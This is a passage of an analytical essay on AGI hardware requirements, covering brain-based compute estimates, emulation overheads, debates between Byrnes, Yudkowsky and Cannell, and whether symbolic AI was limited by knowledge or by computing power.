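The idea comes from the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can read a description of any other Turing machine and carry out its instructions. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, stresses that the universal machine fetches and executes the other machine's own instructions, not different ones that would give the same result.

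A rule-based system could run a simple model of the brain. It would store statements such as "neuron 41 has voltage 0.8" and "neuron 41 connects to neuron 97 with strength 0.3". One rule would make a neuron fire and reset its voltage to zero whenever the voltage passes 1. Another would then add the connection strength to the voltage of each neuron that the firing neuron connects to.

This works, but slowly. When a spike reaches a synapse, a program written directly for the purpose may need a single addition. The rule-based system has to notice that a rule applies, find the statement about the connection, fetch the two numbers, add them, and replace the old statement about the voltage with a new one. If it takes k operations for each operation of the direct program, then:

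C*(symbolic) ≤ k × N

With N = 10¹⁵ and k = 100, the bound is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about a quarter of the peak speed of the Fugaku supercomputer.

The value of 100 is only an illustration, since k depends heavily on how the system finds the statements it needs. With a good index, it can go straight to them. If it had to read through 10¹⁴ statements about synapses every time, k would be at least 10¹⁴ and the bound would rise to 10²⁹. Memory would be a problem even with a good index. At 100 bytes per statement, 10¹⁴ synapses take up 10 million gigabytes, several times what Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a human-scale brain simulation. The bound doesn't automatically cover every symbolic language, because designers restrict some so that every query is certain to finish.

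A symbolic system that simulates a brain is still symbolic in a literal sense, since it stores explicit statements and draws inferences from them. But if someone asks it whether a penguin can fly, it reaches "no" by applying rules about voltages an enormous number of times, and none of its statements mentions penguins. Its knowledge of birds is in the connection strengths, as in any other simulation of neurons. So its design is that of a simulated brain, written in a symbolic language.

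It also lacks what makes symbolic systems attractive. An engineer can't look up what is stored in it about penguins, correct a mistake by editing one statement, or follow its reasoning. To build it, she would need the same facts about neurons as someone building the simulation directly, and running it would take a hundred times as much computation. So the slowdown bound is mathematically sound but of little use to a forecaster. The bound no longer applies if we count only systems that represent their knowledge of the world explicitly, and C*(symbolic) could again be any size.

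### What imitation costs

Byrnes uses two examples to illustrate how much computation it takes to imitate another machine. In the first, a laptop has to multiply two numbers. Its processor can do this directly in a few clock cycles. The laptop could also simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, as the chip does the multiplication. It would then have to track how thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors affect one another, and would take orders of magnitude longer to get the same answer.

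The second is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that generally ran at 3 megahertz. Byrnes cites a 2011 Ars Technica article about a programmer who set out to write a perfectly faithful emulator for it. He struggled to make his program keep up with the console on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock ran 1,000 times as fast. In the 1990s, people were happily playing the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, only about eight times the console's speed, using emulators that needed patches for particular games and didn't always get every pixel right. The article also describes a program that simulates old games down to the last transistor. In 2011, the fastest computer available couldn't run even *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed that way.

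The extra computing power needed for imitation therefore depends heavily on what has to stay the same. A factor of eight may be enough to reproduce the game, but reproducing every detail of the console's timing may take a factor of 1,000 or more. Using these two factors as values of k would put the bound for a rule-based copy of the brain between about 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This range is only a rough guide, because a console and a PC are both conventional computers, clock speed is a crude measure of work, and a system of rules running simulated neurons might have a quite different overhead.

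The examples also bear on N itself, because they illustrate Cao's point about how much computing power it takes to simulate neurons. Byrnes uses them to argue that a program that did the brain's job directly would need much less. One weakness in the comparison is that people know the calculator chip multiplies, so they can replace the simulation with the laptop's own multiplication, but nobody can yet say what the equivalent operation is for most circuits in the brain.

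In *Building brain-inspired AGI*, Byrnes replies that the useful function of a circuit can be much simpler than its mechanism. His best example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons in crustaceans. Biologists have mapped its connections and studied it for decades, but they still can't fully explain how it works. Its function is to produce a rhythm, which Byrnes says he could write in one line of Python.

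If that is typical, programmers with a quite different design could replace brain circuits one by one with ordinary code, without simulating any neurons. But a rhythm is an easy case because anyone can recognise it without understanding the cells that produce it. The circuits that let a person plan or spot a flaw in an argument are harder to describe by their function. Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, which he sees as a fairly uniform system for learning patterns and making predictions. He is much less sure about the regions that control instincts. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, in which case its purpose would have no simple description.

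### Is the brain impossible to model?

Not everyone accepts that a computer could do what the brain does. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in both editions of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, 2025) that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, from complex systems, which evolve, depend on their context and have no stable set of possible states. They class computers as logic systems and the brain as a complex system. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they write that a machine could at best partially emulate the human mind, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that speed and hardware do not matter, because computers execute algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models.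 If nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no amount of computation will reproduce its behaviour. If this rules out AGI, C*(A) is infinite for every design and brain-based estimates are useless.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to create "a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system." Without this premise, their argument would count against brain emulation but not against other designs.

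Rapaport, a computer scientist who also works in philosophy, rejects this premise. He distinguishes simulating a behaviour, which means computing the same function by any method, from emulating it, which means computing it in the same way. He thinks most AI researchers only want to simulate. He adds that there is no generic brain to emulate. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. He compares the argument to claiming that nobody can reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough.

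Rapaport also doubts that Landgrebe and Smith have shown the brain is impossible to model. He finds that they assert that there can be no mathematical method for modelling complex systems, but give evidence only that nobody knows one. They have nothing comparable to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They expect mathematicians to invent new kinds of models, but say that modelling complex systems would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and suggests that physicists before Newton could have said the same about calculus.

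Much of Rapaport's reply is that a model need not be perfect, since people drive cars and hold conversations with a very incomplete understanding of the world. Landgrebe and Smith object that they never asked for perfection. In their view, nobody knows how to model even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error, at any level of exactness. That is a fair correction, but even if nobody knows how to do this, it doesn't follow that it can't be done. Rapaport shows that they haven't proved AGI impossible, but he doesn't show that it is possible.

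The philosopher Jonathan Simon, in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, says the argument relies on an equivocation between emulating a particular thing and emulating the kind of thing it is. He argues that one of the premises is false on either reading. A weather model's forecast drifts away from the actual weather within a couple of weeks, but the model can go on producing realistic weather. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon stop matching the thoughts of the person it was based on and still think as well as that person, just as two people can have different thoughts about the same problem and both solve it.

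Landgrebe and Smith could be right about the brain even if they are wrong about AGI. If no model of the brain is good enough to do the brain's tasks, but AGI doesn't require one, then a symbolic or hybrid AGI might be possible, while N would lose its support wherever it came from a model of neurons. Such an AGI could need any amount of computing power. People who expect AGI to be unlike a brain should find this possibility more troubling than a general claim that machines can't think, because they can't dismiss it by pointing to AI's successes.

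### Enough hardware, but no program

Even if the argument from existence is sound, it proves only that a suitable program exists. Carlsmith warns that the right software "may be very hard to create", so correct hardware estimates wouldn't imply that AI systems as capable as the brain will come soon.

Hardware can help produce the software when a system learns. According to Carlsmith, training turns computation and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to make. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing about 5 million games against itself. A faster computer doesn't help in this way when people write the rules by hand, as they did for MYCIN.

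One can try to extend the argument from existence to learning. A newborn can become a competent engineer in about 20 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain would perform about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. So if a program could start with whatever a newborn starts with and learn as a child does, that much training compute would be enough.

But this too is a bound on the best design. Byrnes points out that a person uses about 20 times as much computation in growing up to be an engineer as in doing a year's work as one. For AI, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, apparently extrapolated from language models, that puts the same ratio at several hundred million. Both numbers are rough, but they differ by a factor of about ten million, so a forecaster who assumed that a language model would divide its computation between learning and working as a person does would have been badly wrong. Byrnes says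 he has no great explanation for the gap beyond the fact that the algorithms are different.

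## Whether a different design could need far less than the brain

The brain's figure would be a lower bound only if every design needed at least that much computing power, or C*(A) ≥ N for every A in the notation above. A single design that needed less would refute it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that such designs must exist, although he doesn't describe one. He compares them with the number of operations the brain puts to good use, which is a tougher standard than the computing power needed to simulate every neuron. He gives three main reasons: chips can perform sequential steps much faster than neurons can, chips are exact while neurons are noisy, and evolution has had little time to refine general intelligence.

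### Serial and parallel steps

A processor that does 1,000 operations a second can do the work of 1,000 processors that each do one operation a second, by taking their jobs in turn. But the 1,000 slow processors can't match the fast one when each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose a program scrambles a number by a fixed recipe, then scrambles the result, and so on for a million steps. If there is no shortcut, a machine that takes 100 steps a second needs almost three hours, and a billion such machines side by side would be no faster. A chip that takes a billion steps a second could finish in a few milliseconds.

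Neurons are slow. A typical one can fire at most about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists' "100-step rule" holds that anything the brain does as quickly as perception must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by having billions of neurons work at once. Yudkowsky compares it to running a spreadsheet on a computer that takes 100 steps a second. The computer might need a billion processors to keep up, but that wouldn't mean spreadsheets inherently require a lot of computation.

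A slow machine can end up doing more work in total than a fast one because it has time for fewer steps in sequence. To find a name among a million in a single step, a machine has to compare it with every entry at once, which takes a million comparisons. If the list is in alphabetical order, a program can keep halving the range and finish in about 20 comparisons, which is 50,000 times less work, but it has to make them in sequence. Those 20 steps are a fifth of what the 100-step rule allows for the whole task, so a brain that has to respond quickly might do better to compare every entry at once.

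But this only proves that some tasks take fewer operations when done in series. Brightening each of a million points in a picture takes a million operations, whether one fast processor does them in turn or many slow ones do them at once. Yudkowsky doesn't show which kind of task makes up most intellectual work. Long chains of inference look more like the scrambling program, which is encouraging for symbolic systems, while much of vision looks more like brightening the picture. The 100-step rule also doesn't restrict slower thinking, since an hour at 100 steps a second allows 360,000 steps.

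In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes suggests that the whole cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons, is a workaround for how slowly signals travel along nerve fibres. If so, a machine with fast wires could leave it out. This would save a smaller share of the brain's computation than of its neurons, because the cerebellum has a smaller share of the synapses.

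Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that serial computation "simply doesn't scale." A purely serial computer runs at a few billion instructions a second at best, and much less if it often has to wait for data from distant parts of its memory. Modern chips owe most of their speed to doing many things at once. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card, can reach 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, but its clock ticks only about 2.5 billion times a second, so it has to do about 33,000 operations per tick. A program that consisted of one long chain of steps would leave nearly all of that capacity idle. A card's FLOP/s can therefore greatly overstate its value to a design that depends on serial speed. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's point that such a program might need few operations in the first place.

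Cannell also thinks the brain takes close to the minimum number of steps. People recognise complex scenes in between a tenth of a second and a second, which is time for roughly a dozen to a hundred steps of about 10 milliseconds. He concludes that no machine on ordinary chips could think much faster than an artificial brain running on equivalent hardware at the same clock speed. A reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell's reply to Yudkowsky, objected that a machine can have more hardware than a brain. That is true, but it doesn't change the minimum computation a machine needs. Cannell's argument doesn't establish that minimum either, because a process with few steps can still take many operations. Looking up a name in one step, for example, takes more operations than looking it up in several.

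### Exact and noisy operations

A computer can imitate a noisy operation with little computation by doing the exact operation and adding a random number. Getting exact results from noisy parts is harder. Yudkowsky says that neurons could be arranged to add 16-bit numbers exactly, but that this would take more synapses than the number of transistors a chip needs to do it.

His example of human arithmetic is 16,986 + 11,398. A chip can do this in one instruction. A person might take five seconds, during which a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The comparison is a little unfair, because the brain is also seeing, hearing and maintaining balance during that time. Even so, the brain is very inefficient at arithmetic, and the question is how much other intellectual work it does as inefficiently.

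Cannell concedes in a footnote that the case for the brain being inefficient is "quite strong" for economically important tasks of recent origin, such as multiplying large numbers. His claims of efficiency are about tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision, and they don't cover the methods people learn and use to discover new physics or design algorithms. Much of what people would want an AGI to do therefore falls outside his argument.

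High numerical precision may be of little use for perception. Cannell cites research suggesting that neural networks can learn with only 5 to 8 bits of precision per connection. He estimates that digital multiplication begins to beat analogue multiplication, the kind synapses do, at about 8 bits, so a digital chip has no clear advantage at lower precision.

Errors matter more in a long argument. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, a chain of 100 steps is right only 37% of the time, and a noisy machine has to check or repeat its work to do better. A symbolic system on an ordinary chip makes almost no errors in applying its rules, although the rules themselves may be wrong. So exactness, like serial speed, helps most with the work symbolic systems are meant to do.

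### How well evolution has tuned the brain

Yudkowsky's third reason is that complicated systems that evolved recently are still very wasteful. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the fuel used by cells, may be close to perfectly efficient, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it. Neurons are younger, and they have to pump thousands of ions across their membranes to recover from each spike. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy for its computation. The brain's "software" for general intelligence is younger still, and he expects it to be less than 1% efficient.

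Cannell disputes what the energy figure implies. Landauer's minimum applies to a switch that gives the wrong answer half the time, and a reliable one can need about 50 times as much energy. Signals also lose energy along every nanometre of wire. An analogue device needs about 100,000 charge carriers to multiply with 8-bit precision. At a tenth of an electronvolt each, they use 10,000 electronvolts, about half a million times Landauer's minimum for one bit, so an efficient synapse could have a gap roughly as large as Yudkowsky's. The match is partly luck, because most synapses are less precise and could work with less energy. Cannell concludes that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for a machine of its size.

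Byrnes is sceptical of arguments that the brain must be near Landauer's limit. He points out that many nerve fibres spend energy on ion pumps along their whole length to move a bit from one place to another, which involves no irreversible computation. Cannell would count this energy as an unavoidable requirement of wiring.

Settling the dispute over energy would reveal little about how many operations intelligence needs, because a brain could use little energy per operation and still perform more operations than necessary. Yudkowsky uses the energy figure mostly to illustrate the quality of evolution's designs, and his argument depends more on how recently general intelligence evolved. Cannell describes the cortex and the regions that work with it as a generic system that learns whatever its inputs provide, and thinks humans are unusual only in having such a large brain for their energy budget.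 If he is right, people reason with a larger amount of old mammalian machinery, which evolution has had far longer to refine than Yudkowsky suggests. If reasoning depends on newer machinery, Yudkowsky's expectation of waste is more plausible.

Cannell's other evidence that the brain's circuits are efficient is that engineers and evolution arrived at similar solutions. Neural networks trained on natural images develop early layers that resemble the first stage of the visual cortex, and neural networks have come to dominate AI. This is decent evidence that the brain's way of seeing is hard to improve on, but much weaker evidence about reasoning. Engineers borrowed the idea of neural networks from the brain, and comparing their solutions with evolution's would not reveal a design that needs much less computation if neither had found it.

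Byrnes takes a position between the two. When people propose a better structure for intelligence, he usually thinks either that the brain already works that way or that the brain's way is better. He expects that leaving out irrelevant jobs such as smell would save perhaps a factor of 2. He also allows for a larger but uncertain saving, because human brains have hardly evolved since science began and so are unlikely to have the best structure for doing it.

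### The 286 and the home computer from 1995

In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said that a superintelligent designer could probably get general intelligence at human level and speed out of a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, perhaps with worse fine motor control. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though getting close might take a hundred or a thousand years.

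Byrnes knows of no written justification for either guess. Yudkowsky's three reasons can't justify them, because they suggest that a different design could need less computation but not how much less. The fastest 286 in Intel's data sheet ran at 12.5 megahertz and took seven clock cycles to add a number from memory, so it could do about 1.8 million additions a second. A designer would have to cut 10¹⁵ operations a second by a factor of more than 500 million to reach that rate.

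Some limits on such savings hold for every design. One is that information can't affect a program's answer unless the program reads it. Moravec's retina handles a million points ten times a second, so a program that reads each point just once needs at least 10⁷ operations a second. The 286 is nearly six times too slow for that, even before it does any further processing. Byrnes mentions a commenter who rejected the 286 guess for this reason, and finds the objection plausible.

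Even a coarser picture of 320 by 240 has 76,800 points. A standard filter that combines each point with its eight neighbours takes nine multiplications and nine additions per point, or about 180 clock cycles on a 286. Filtering the whole picture would take over a second, which is too slow for catching a ball. But a clever program could check one point in sixteen until it found the ball, then read only a small patch around it in later pictures. People do something similar, because their eyes see sharply only in a small area at the centre of their view. The processor's speed limits how many points a program can read, but a good design may need to read very few.

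Fast vision is also probably not part of the task, since people blind from birth are generally intelligent. Someone reading five words a second takes in about 30 characters a second, and a 286 could do 60,000 additions for each character. Some intellectual work requires pictures, such as reading an X-ray or a circuit diagram, but the program could usually spend several seconds on each. So the input limit rules out a 286 that processes images of the world in as much detail as the retina does, but not one that reads and writes.

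### Memory, and when computation can replace it

A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes of memory, or about 1.3 × 10⁸ bits. A memory of *b* bits can hold the answers to at most *b* unrelated yes-or-no questions, whether the answers are stored as sentences or as connection strengths. So if a task requires knowledge that can't be compressed below a certain size, every design needs at least that much memory.

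Nobody knows how much knowledge general intelligence requires, but Byrnes estimates how much an adult has. He thinks at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores things a language model also learns, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He guesses that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and holds 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. That implies about 1 gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex, and 10 gigabytes, or roughly 10¹¹ bits, for all of it. As a check, he notes that permanently storing 100 bits a second for 25 years would give about the same total. The brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, so this is only a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

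The 286 has about 600 times less memory than that. But Byrnes is estimating a ceiling on what a person knows, which isn't a minimum for AGI. People know a lot that has nothing to do with their ability to learn a new job. At about 10 bits per word, the 286's 16 megabytes could hold 13 million words of compressed text, or around 130 long books, if the program took up no room. Byrnes has only a hunch that this is too little for a machine that has to do everything people can do, but it seems likely.

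A designer could try to save memory by having the machine compute facts when it needs them instead of storing them. This works well when a short rule generates the facts. For example, a computer that can multiply doesn't need to store a multiplication table. It works badly for facts like the melting point of an alloy, which follows from physics in principle but could take an enormous simulation to predict. It doesn't work at all for accidents of history, such as what a word means or who signed a treaty. The machine has to store these facts or look them up elsewhere, which only moves the memory to another device.

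Even where recomputing is possible, it takes time, and Byrnes thinks the 286 is probably too slow to make up for its small memory this way. The home computer from 1995 is more plausible. A typical one could run around 10⁸ instructions a second, enough for ten instructions on every point of Moravec's image, and might have had a hard disk of up to a gigabyte, about a tenth of Byrnes's ceiling. Neither its speed nor its memory clearly rules it out, but no one has given a reason to think it would be enough.

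| Machine | Operations per second | Storage in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 286 | 2 × 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁸ at most |
| Home computer from 1995 | about 10⁸ | about 8 × 10⁹ on disk |
| RTX 4090 graphics card | 8 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹¹ |

### Byrnes's estimate

Byrnes makes a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky and explains his reasoning. He considers an AGI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after it becomes widely known how to build one. He gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an RTX 4090, could run it at human speed, and an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

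He starts from Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second and lowers the upper end to 10¹⁴. The higher figure assumed 10¹⁵ synapses, a number he traces to an unexplained figure in a talk and a calculation that rounded several numbers up. He then allows one FLOP per spike through a synapse, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100. One study he finds plausible suggests that part of what synapses do amounts to simple ANDs and ORs, which would take even less computation.

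This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Byrnes would cut it by roughly another factor of 100 because a sensible program would skip the simulation, as in his pocket calculator example, but he admits that he doesn't justify the number 100. Because he expects these savings, he calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090 comes close to that speed. Like Carlsmith's figure, the bound is not a minimum, and it covers only brain-like programs.

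The card has to supply knowledge to the program as well as do arithmetic. It can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it could go through 10 gigabytes of knowledge 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely enough, because people don't seem to consult everything they know each time they have a thought. For example, someone may not notice that a painting resembles a drawing from their schooldays until a friend mentions the drawing. If the brain checked every memory several times a second, they would have noticed the resemblance without the reminder.

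In June 2024, Byrnes added two corrections. First, a reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text alone might take about 3 gigabytes, and possibly much more. Byrnes is now comfortable only with a ceiling of 100 gigabytes, or about 10¹² bits. Second, he had confused the useful information in a memory with its capacity. A learning system may need a lot of spare room to track hypotheses about the world, nearly all of which will turn out to be false.

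Byrnes kept his headline probabilities, saying that he had already left enough margin. For the single gaming PC, the first correction seems more serious than he suggests. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes of knowledge wouldn't fit. Even if it did, the card could read through it only ten times a second. Byrnes could reply that 100 gigabytes is an upper limit and that most of it would be unused at any moment, but both replies depend on how the program is designed.

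### Cannell's objection about graphics cards

Cannell accepts that about 10¹⁴ spikes pass through the brain's synapses each second, but in a comment on Byrnes's post he denies that a graphics card with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could therefore do the same work. Graphics cards reach their top speed when they multiply dense grids of numbers. Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, so a dense grid of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros. Cannell estimates that the grid would have at least 10¹⁵ entries and that updating them 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

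The card would also spend most of its time waiting for data. To run one artificial brain, it has to fetch each connection strength from memory and use it only once. This takes about one byte per FLOP, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second, but the RTX 4090 can fetch only 10¹², so Cannell concludes that one mind would need 100 cards. If many copies ran together, each fetch could serve all of them. In *Brain Efficiency*, he suggests that just holding a brain-sized network would take about 1,000 graphics processors, but that they could then run about 1,000 copies of it.

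Byrnes thinks a good program could store the brain's knowledge much more compactly. Cannell replies that compact storage takes more computation to use. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but a program has to run the whole network to find the colour of a single point. An index of the scene takes up much more space, but the program reads only a few entries. Cannell thinks the brain uses the larger, faster kind of storage.

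Byrnes doubts that the brain uses computation so efficiently. He assumes that the language areas make up a tenth of the cortex and that having a thought takes about 0.3 seconds. If the whole cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the language areas would use 3 × 10¹² FLOP for that thought. He estimates that GPT-3 uses a tenth of that for a vaguely comparable amount of work. Cannell puts the brain's total lower and GPT-3's computation higher, which makes the two about equal, and adds that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth of the data. Both sides' estimates are too uncertain for a tenfold difference to settle the argument.

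Cannell's objection is a good reason to doubt that one gaming PC could run a brain-like program, but it doesn't set a lower bound for other designs, which may not need a brain-sized network. Symbolic systems can have a similar problem with memory, though. A program that follows links from one stored fact to another often has to fetch each fact before it can locate the next. If each fetch from main memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, the program can follow only about ten million links a second, however many FLOP/s the computer can do. It can follow several chains at once only if the problem contains chains that don't depend on one another. The speed of such a program depends mainly on how long memory fetches take, which an estimate in FLOP/s doesn't measure.

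### How far software can improve

People who study a possible "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without extra hardware, need to know how much improvement is possible. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* argues that gains from software must eventually level off, and that progress could slow long before then because improvements get harder to find. This argument shows that AGI needs some minimum amount of hardware, but not how much.

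Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include the distance to this limit as one of three main factors in their model. In the discussion of the paper, Davidson concedes that the real uncertainty about this distance is far wider than the range they used in their simulations. He thinks a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate. If so, very little work has gone into a number that matters a great deal to this dispute.

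Past improvements are a poor guide to how little hardware AGI could need. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that most software progress might come from better data, and that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from a few changes that help more as training compute grows. Such changes would be least useful for fitting AGI onto a small computer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that the savings from tuning a language model for a particular size and type of hardware are always limited, and that programmers can keep finding new savings only because the hardware and models keep changing.

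These findings are about language models, and a different design could have a much lower limit. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that there is a far more powerful and fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has discovered yet. If he is right, we can't use the trend in language models to work out how little computing power AGI needs.

Even if an AGI could run on a gaming PC, researchers might have to wait for much larger computers to find its design. For Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past algorithmic advances and ran some small tests. The team found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate, and couldn't simply be scaled up from smaller versions.

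## Whether symbolic systems lack knowledge or computing power

Most researchers who built symbolic systems didn't think slow computers were holding them back. Some thought the field lacked ideas, and others thought their programs didn't know enough about the world. If either group was right, a brain-based hardware estimate measures computing power, which symbolic AI already has plenty of. Moravec disagreed with them and thought they had noticed only the small part of human thinking that needs little computation.

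### The symbolic case

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the earliest AI programs, proposed the central claim of symbolic AI, that being a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores structures made of symbols and has processes that create, copy, change and delete them. By "necessary", Newell and Simon meant that anything generally intelligent, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. By "sufficient", they meant that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. "Large enough" is the closest this hypothesis comes to mentioning hardware, and they did not say how large.

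McCarthy thought that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough. He held that programs have plenty of speed and memory, and that their abilities match the mechanisms their designers understand well enough to write down. He noticed that programs may have some abilities that children don't usually develop until their teens, but lack others that two-year-olds have. He took this unevenness as a sign of what designers did and didn't understand.

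In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) offers another explanation for the same pattern. On his account, two-year-olds outdo programs because seeing and grasping take far more computation than algebra. AI laboratories commonly believed that readily available computers could match any human skill, given the right program. This seemed obvious in the 1950s, when one computer did the arithmetic of thousands of clerks. But arithmetic made computers look more powerful relative to the brain than they were, he argues, because the brain is so inefficient at it. If someone could rewire its neurons into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, a person would beat an early computer by a factor of a million. Researchers in computer vision never shared the laboratories' belief, because a 1 MIPS machine took seconds just to scan an image and hours to analyse it seriously.

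Both explanations fit the facts about toddlers, so we can't use those facts to choose between them. McCarthy's is more convincing for a program like MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections. It did better than medical students and practising doctors as long as its users respected its limits. It included concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none for patients, hospitals, death or events in time. Running it on a computer a thousand times faster would have produced the same diagnosis sooner, but would not have added the missing concepts.

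Douglas Lenat thought symbolic systems mainly lacked knowledge. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, he proposed that a program must know a great deal about the world in which it operates to perform a complex task well, which he called the Knowledge Principle. Under his Breadth Hypothesis, a program must also be able to fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with distant subjects to cope with surprises. In a longer version from 1991, he and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that apply expert knowledge, also proposed that intelligence does not require a sophisticated control method that has yet to be discovered.

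McCarthy disagreed with that last point. He wrote that a few people expected human-level intelligence to come from writing more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts, but that most researchers thought new fundamental ideas were needed. The difference affects forecasting because a manager can at least try to budget for entering facts.

Lenat based his view partly on two of his own programs, which Yuxi Liu describes in the retrospective *Cyc*. The first, the Automated Mathematician, began in the 1970s with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. It arrived at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture, then ran out of interesting things to do. Lenat estimated that each discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics and that each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. The two numbers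 cancel, so a program with 300 heuristics should make about 300 discoveries. His next program, EURISKO, could also invent new heuristics. It helped him win a tournament in designing fleets for a space-battle game, though he gave himself 60% of the credit. Eventually it too ran out of interesting things to do.

EURISKO used about 1,300 hours of computer time. At 1 MIPS, it would have run under 5 trillion instructions, which, by Moravec's estimate, a brain could match in a twentieth of a second. Moravec could therefore argue that the experiment had hardly begun. But the Automated Mathematician stopped because it rated none of the tasks left on its list as worth doing, not because it ran out of time, so a faster machine would have reached that point sooner.

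### What knowledge does to the cost of search

A symbolic system spends most of its computation on search when it lacks the knowledge to choose its next step. Suppose a proof takes 10 steps and 10 rules could apply at each one. A program that tries everything has to follow 10¹⁰, or ten billion, paths. Adding one piece of knowledge, a rule of thumb that cuts the options at each step from 10 to 3, reduces this to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths, about 170,000 times fewer.

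A search with *b* options at each of *d* steps has *bᵈ* paths. Faster hardware increases the number of paths a program can follow in a given time, while knowledge lowers *b*. With 10 options per step, a computer must be ten times faster to handle a proof one step longer in the same time. Moravec estimated that computing power at a given price doubled about once a year in the 1990s. At that rate, researchers would have waited more than three years for one extra step, and more than 17 years for hardware to provide what the rule of thumb provides immediately.

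Applying the rule takes time, which offsets some of the saving, and the rule may discard the right answer. If it keeps the correct option 95% of the time at each step, it keeps every step of a particular 10-step proof only about 60% of the time. Someone also has to find the rule, either by thinking about the problem or by having a program learn it from experience.

A neuron count is a poor guide to how much computation a symbolic system needs, because the number of synapses in a brain and the rate at which spikes reach them don't determine how many options a program has to consider at each step. Two programs with the same design and goal could differ by a factor of 170,000 in the computation they need because one of them has an extra rule.

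Liu reports that Lenat and Feigenbaum once used a neuron count to estimate how many concepts a program with common sense would need. They started from a trillion brain cells and assumed that each cell handles a one-step inference between one pair of concepts. That gives about a million concepts, because a million times a million is a trillion. They got similar totals from the size of encyclopedias and from how many things a child might learn per hour. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, the first method gives about 300,000 concepts. The assumption that each cell handles one pair has no support from neuroscience.

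Search can also require far more computation than a brain can perform. McCarthy mentions the problem of deciding whether a set of statements in simple logic can all be true. With 100 basic facts that may each be true or false, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. A computer checking 10¹⁵ of them a second would need about 40 million years to check them all. In the richer logic that many symbolic systems use, no method can always decide whether a statement is a theorem. A program that lists every possible proof will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise it may search forever.

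McCarthy didn't think these results counted against AI, because people can't solve such problems in general either. They often solve particular cases quickly, and an AGI only has to do as well as they do. He admitted that neither AI researchers nor specialists in computational difficulty had identified precisely what makes those cases manageable. Until someone does, worst-case figures overstate what a symbolic AGI would need, but nobody knows by how much. (Programs that solve such problems have improved greatly, as the next section describes.)

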